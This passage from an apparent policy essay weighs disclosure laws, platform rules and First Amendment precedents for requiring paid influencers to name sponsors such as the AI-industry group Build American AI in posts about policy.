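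The bill would require more disclosure from Build American AI if it moved into elections. The Office of Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse's *DISCLOSE Act of 2026 One Pager* (2026) explains that groups spending more than $10,000 on elections or judicial nominations would have to disclose donors who gave more than $10,000, even if the money passed through other organisations. Their political ads would also have to name top funders. But a group could pay for its election work from a separate fund and disclose only that fund's donors, so the people paying for its policy campaigns could stay anonymous.

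The Honest Ads Act, introduced in an earlier Congress, came closer to covering issue advocacy. It would have covered online issue ads as well as election ads and required the largest platforms to keep public files on them, according to a summary by ModernAction. A boosted version of Madson's video might have appeared in such a file. An ordinary paid post probably would not, because Instagram sells no advertising when SM4 pays a creator directly. The bill does not appear to have been reintroduced in the current Congress.

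The bill described in *Rep. Anna Paulina Luna Introduces Bipartisan Bill Requiring Influencers to Disclose Payments*, from Luna's office, would apply only to creators working for foreign governments, so it would not cover anyone Build American AI paid.

California has strengthened its 2023 influencer law. Austin (2026), in *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters*, reported that the state's Fair Political Practices Commission could until now only ask a court to order a disclosure, which could take months. A new law, which CalMatters' *AB 1130* (2026) lists as enacted on 19 September, allows fines on both the creator and the committee that paid, up to $5,000 per violation according to Austin. The committee must also mark such payments in its campaign reports. The law still does not cover posts about policy.

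Another new California law, this one on policy campaigns, bars organisations that employ lobbyists from trying to create "a fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor" of proposed state legislation or regulation, according to Nakano (2026) in *Legislative Update*. If Build American AI employed lobbyists in Sacramento and paid mothers to recite worries they did not have about a state AI bill, someone could file a complaint. But the law does not require anyone to name a sponsor, and the April posts did not concern a California proposal.

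Austin reported in August that New York's legislature was considering a disclosure rule for paid political posts and that bills in Utah and Georgia had failed.

### Platform rules and a voluntary code

Instagram already requires creators to tag the paying partner, so it needs better compliance more than a new rule. It could refuse to display a paid partnership label until the creator names a partner. It could also ask creators who write "#ad" in a caption to name the partner. Together, these changes would probably have caught Linke's and Madson's posts, since both women admitted that someone had paid. TikTok could make its optional partner tag compulsory, but that would not help with paid political posts as long as TikTok bans them.

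Neither change would affect creators who hide the payment altogether. Braeden Sorbo, a conservative creator with more than 2 million TikTok followers, suggested to NOTUS a system like X's community notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. But someone would first have to know about the payment, and nobody could have learned Build American AI's name from Linke's video.

A voluntary code would have made even less difference. In July Rynn Reed, the founder of Creator Congress, an organising hub for influencers interested in politics, introduced a code of conduct that would require creators to make clear when they are paid, even if no law does. She warned of "a race to the bottom" without standards. The Philadelphia Inquirer, in describing the code, mentions no requirement to name the payer. If there is none, Linke and Madson had already done what the code requires. As lifestyle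 creators, they might also have had little reason to join.

### Could a law require the sponsor's name on a post about policy?

A law that put Build American AI's name on these posts would have to cover messages about policy from groups that are not political committees. It would require people to say something they had chosen to leave out, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. The New York Sun's *FEC Seeks Rules Reining in Social Media Influencers Peddling Candidates* reports a related objection, that disclaimers would chill debate on social media. This risk seems small if the law applies only to paid posts and a one-line disclosure is enough to comply.

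The strongest precedent for sponsor identification is Citizens United v. FEC (2010). The case is best known for freeing corporations to spend on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld disclaimer rules. During the 2008 primaries, Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, wanted to run television ads for its film criticizing Hillary Clinton, but objected to having to identify itself in them. The Court applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires a substantial relation between a disclosure rule and a sufficiently important government interest. It reasoned that disclaimers "do not prevent anyone from speaking" and help voters judge who is addressing them.

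The justices also refused to limit disclosure to express advocacy, so a sponsor can't escape it by avoiding the words "vote for". In 2017 the Court affirmed, without a full opinion, a ruling that applied donor disclosure to a nonprofit's planned radio ad about criminal sentencing. But that ad named a senator up for re-election, and the Citizens United ads named a presidential candidate, while Madson's video named nobody. To defend a law that covered Madson's video, the government would have to show that the public's interest in knowing who is speaking extends to policy debates outside elections.

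McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995) is the main obstacle. In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets she had written against a local school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 under a law against anonymous campaign literature. The Supreme Court struck the law down 7–2. It held that a writer's choice to remain anonymous is part of free speech, and that a private citizen's name adds little to what readers can judge from the leaflet itself. Ohio could deal with fraud under narrower laws. The law review article *Consumer Protection, Voter Deception* therefore goes too far in describing campaign finance rulings as consistently upholding disclaimers.

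McIntyre was spending modest sums on her own opinions, whereas Build American AI hired other people to deliver its message. Linke was not anonymous either. Her followers knew who she was, but they were not given the name of the organisation behind the message and could not have learned it from hers. The *McIntyre* Court drew a similar distinction. In an earlier case it had suggested that a state might require corporations to identify themselves in ads about ballot measures, and it said that this did not necessarily apply to an individual like McIntyre.

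Two further rulings support requiring disclosure. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Court upheld a law requiring disclosure by people paid to lobby Congress, and read it as covering letter campaigns they had artificially stimulated. In *Riley* (1988), it struck down North Carolina's requirement that professional fundraisers tell donors how much of the money reached charity, but said a state could make them disclose that they were paid professionals. That disclosure is much like an ad label. Requiring a sponsor's name goes slightly further, but the name is also short and factual.

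Courts would probably uphold a narrow law on paid policy posts under these cases. They would be more likely to strike it down than a law on election ads, because *Citizens United* rested on what voters need to know before they vote.

### What counts as an issue?

A law on "issue" posts would have to define them, and almost any subject can become political. Linke's advice about family schedules became political when she added a remark about where the country should build AI. If creators couldn't tell whether the law covered a post, some would avoid public affairs. Officials could also apply a vague rule more strictly to views they disliked.

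Lawmakers can reduce the problem by basing the duty on who pays.

| What would trigger the duty to name the payer | Would it cover the April posts? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by a political committee | No, if only the nonprofit paid | Sponsors can pay through a nonprofit |
| Payment for a post about a candidate or ballot measure | No | Leaves out policy campaigns |
| Payment for a post about a particular bill | No | Sponsors can avoid mentioning the bill |
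| Payment for a post about a public issue | Madson's probably, Linke's possibly | Someone must decide what an issue is |
| Payment above a set amount by a 501(c)(4) group | Yes, if the fee was high enough | Sponsors can pay through a company or another kind of nonprofit |
| Any payment for any post | Yes | Covers many trivial deals |

Extending the PAID Act to 501(c)(4) groups, with a minimum payment threshold, looks like the most workable of these because nobody would have to decide whether Linke's video was political. The rule would cover some harmless posts, such as a civic league's paid announcement of a summer fair, but naming the league would do little harm. A court might still object that the government has no good reason to require the name on such a post. Lawmakers could answer by exempting posts that only announce events or services.

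### Small creators, vendors and platforms

Dustin Torreverde, a creator in Southern California, told Austin that penalties could be unfair to people trying to make a living, many of whom would struggle to pay for a lawyer. California's new law gives him some reason to worry, because it makes the creator and the committee "jointly and severally liable", so the state could seek the whole fine from either one. A $5,000 fine would equal SM4's offer for a TikTok video.

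Campaign Legal Center suggests exempting payments below a set amount. Lawmakers could also fine the sponsor first, and fine a creator only if she had ignored clear instructions. The PAID Act would require committees to tell people about the disclosure requirement when paying them. Readable text on the video would also satisfy the Act, which answers Sorbo's complaint to NOTUS that a spoken disclosure can "ruin the flow".

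Layers of vendors are a more serious problem, and Takano acknowledges that they could create loopholes. In California, Tom Steyer's campaign for governor hired a firm called Group Project, which hired Gutsy Media, which paid the influencer Josh Greene through his agency, UnderCurrent. Reporters could trace that chain because California makes campaigns report payments to subcontractors. The PAID Act would require a committee to notify only "the person to whom the disbursement is made". In such a chain, that would be the first firm, and the creator might never learn whose name to disclose.

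A better rule would require each firm to pass on the original payer's name and the post to show that name instead of the agency's. Madson's followers would have learned almost nothing from "Paid for by SM4." The rule would have been easy to follow in Build American AI's campaign, where SM4 is the only known intermediary.

Lawmakers might prefer to make Instagram and TikTok responsible, since there are few platforms and many creators. Washington Post v. McManus (2019) makes that risky. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required large websites to publish who bought each political ad and for how much, and to keep records for state inspection. Several newspapers sued, and a federal appeals court blocked the law as applied to them. It objected that Maryland was forcing third parties to speak when it could regulate the people who bought the ads. The burden also gave websites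 a reason to refuse political ads, and Google had already stopped accepting them in the state.

The court in *McManus* did not decide whether Maryland could apply the law to a social media company such as Facebook. But a duty to investigate every creator's sponsor would face the same objections, and a platform could avoid the work by banning paid political content, as TikTok does. *McManus* is less of a problem for a law that puts the duty on the sponsor and the creator. It also does not stop Instagram from enforcing its own tagging rule.

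### Naming the group or naming its donors

If a rule required the videos to name the payer, viewers would see the name of a friendly-sounding organisation but still not know who funds it. Donor disclosure would tell them more, but one objection is that donors could face harassment. The Supreme Court has taken that danger seriously since NAACP v. Alabama (1958), when it stopped Alabama from obtaining the civil rights group's membership lists. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence.

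In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state attorney general the names of their major donors. California said it needed the names to detect fraud and promised to keep them confidential, but it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the donor forms online. The Court held that a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored to the government's interest, even if it need not be the least restrictive option. California collected the names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to start an investigation.

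A law that made every nonprofit name all its donors whenever it paid a creator would probably fail that test, because it would expose people who gave small sums or gave for other purposes. A requirement to name only the largest funders of a campaign would be easier to defend. Federal appeals courts have upheld rules in Rhode Island and San Francisco requiring certain political ads to name top donors, but those rules applied to elections.

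The harassment objection is therefore a good reason to limit donor disclosure, but it does little to justify hiding the group's name, since "Paid for by Build American AI" would not reveal who funds it. Even where a law requires donors' names, a group can seek an exemption under *Citizens United* by showing a reasonable probability that its donors would face threats or reprisals. Public anger over data centres might help an AI group make that case for individual donors. The case would be harder to make for companies, and Nathan Leamer described some of Build American AI's funders as corporate.
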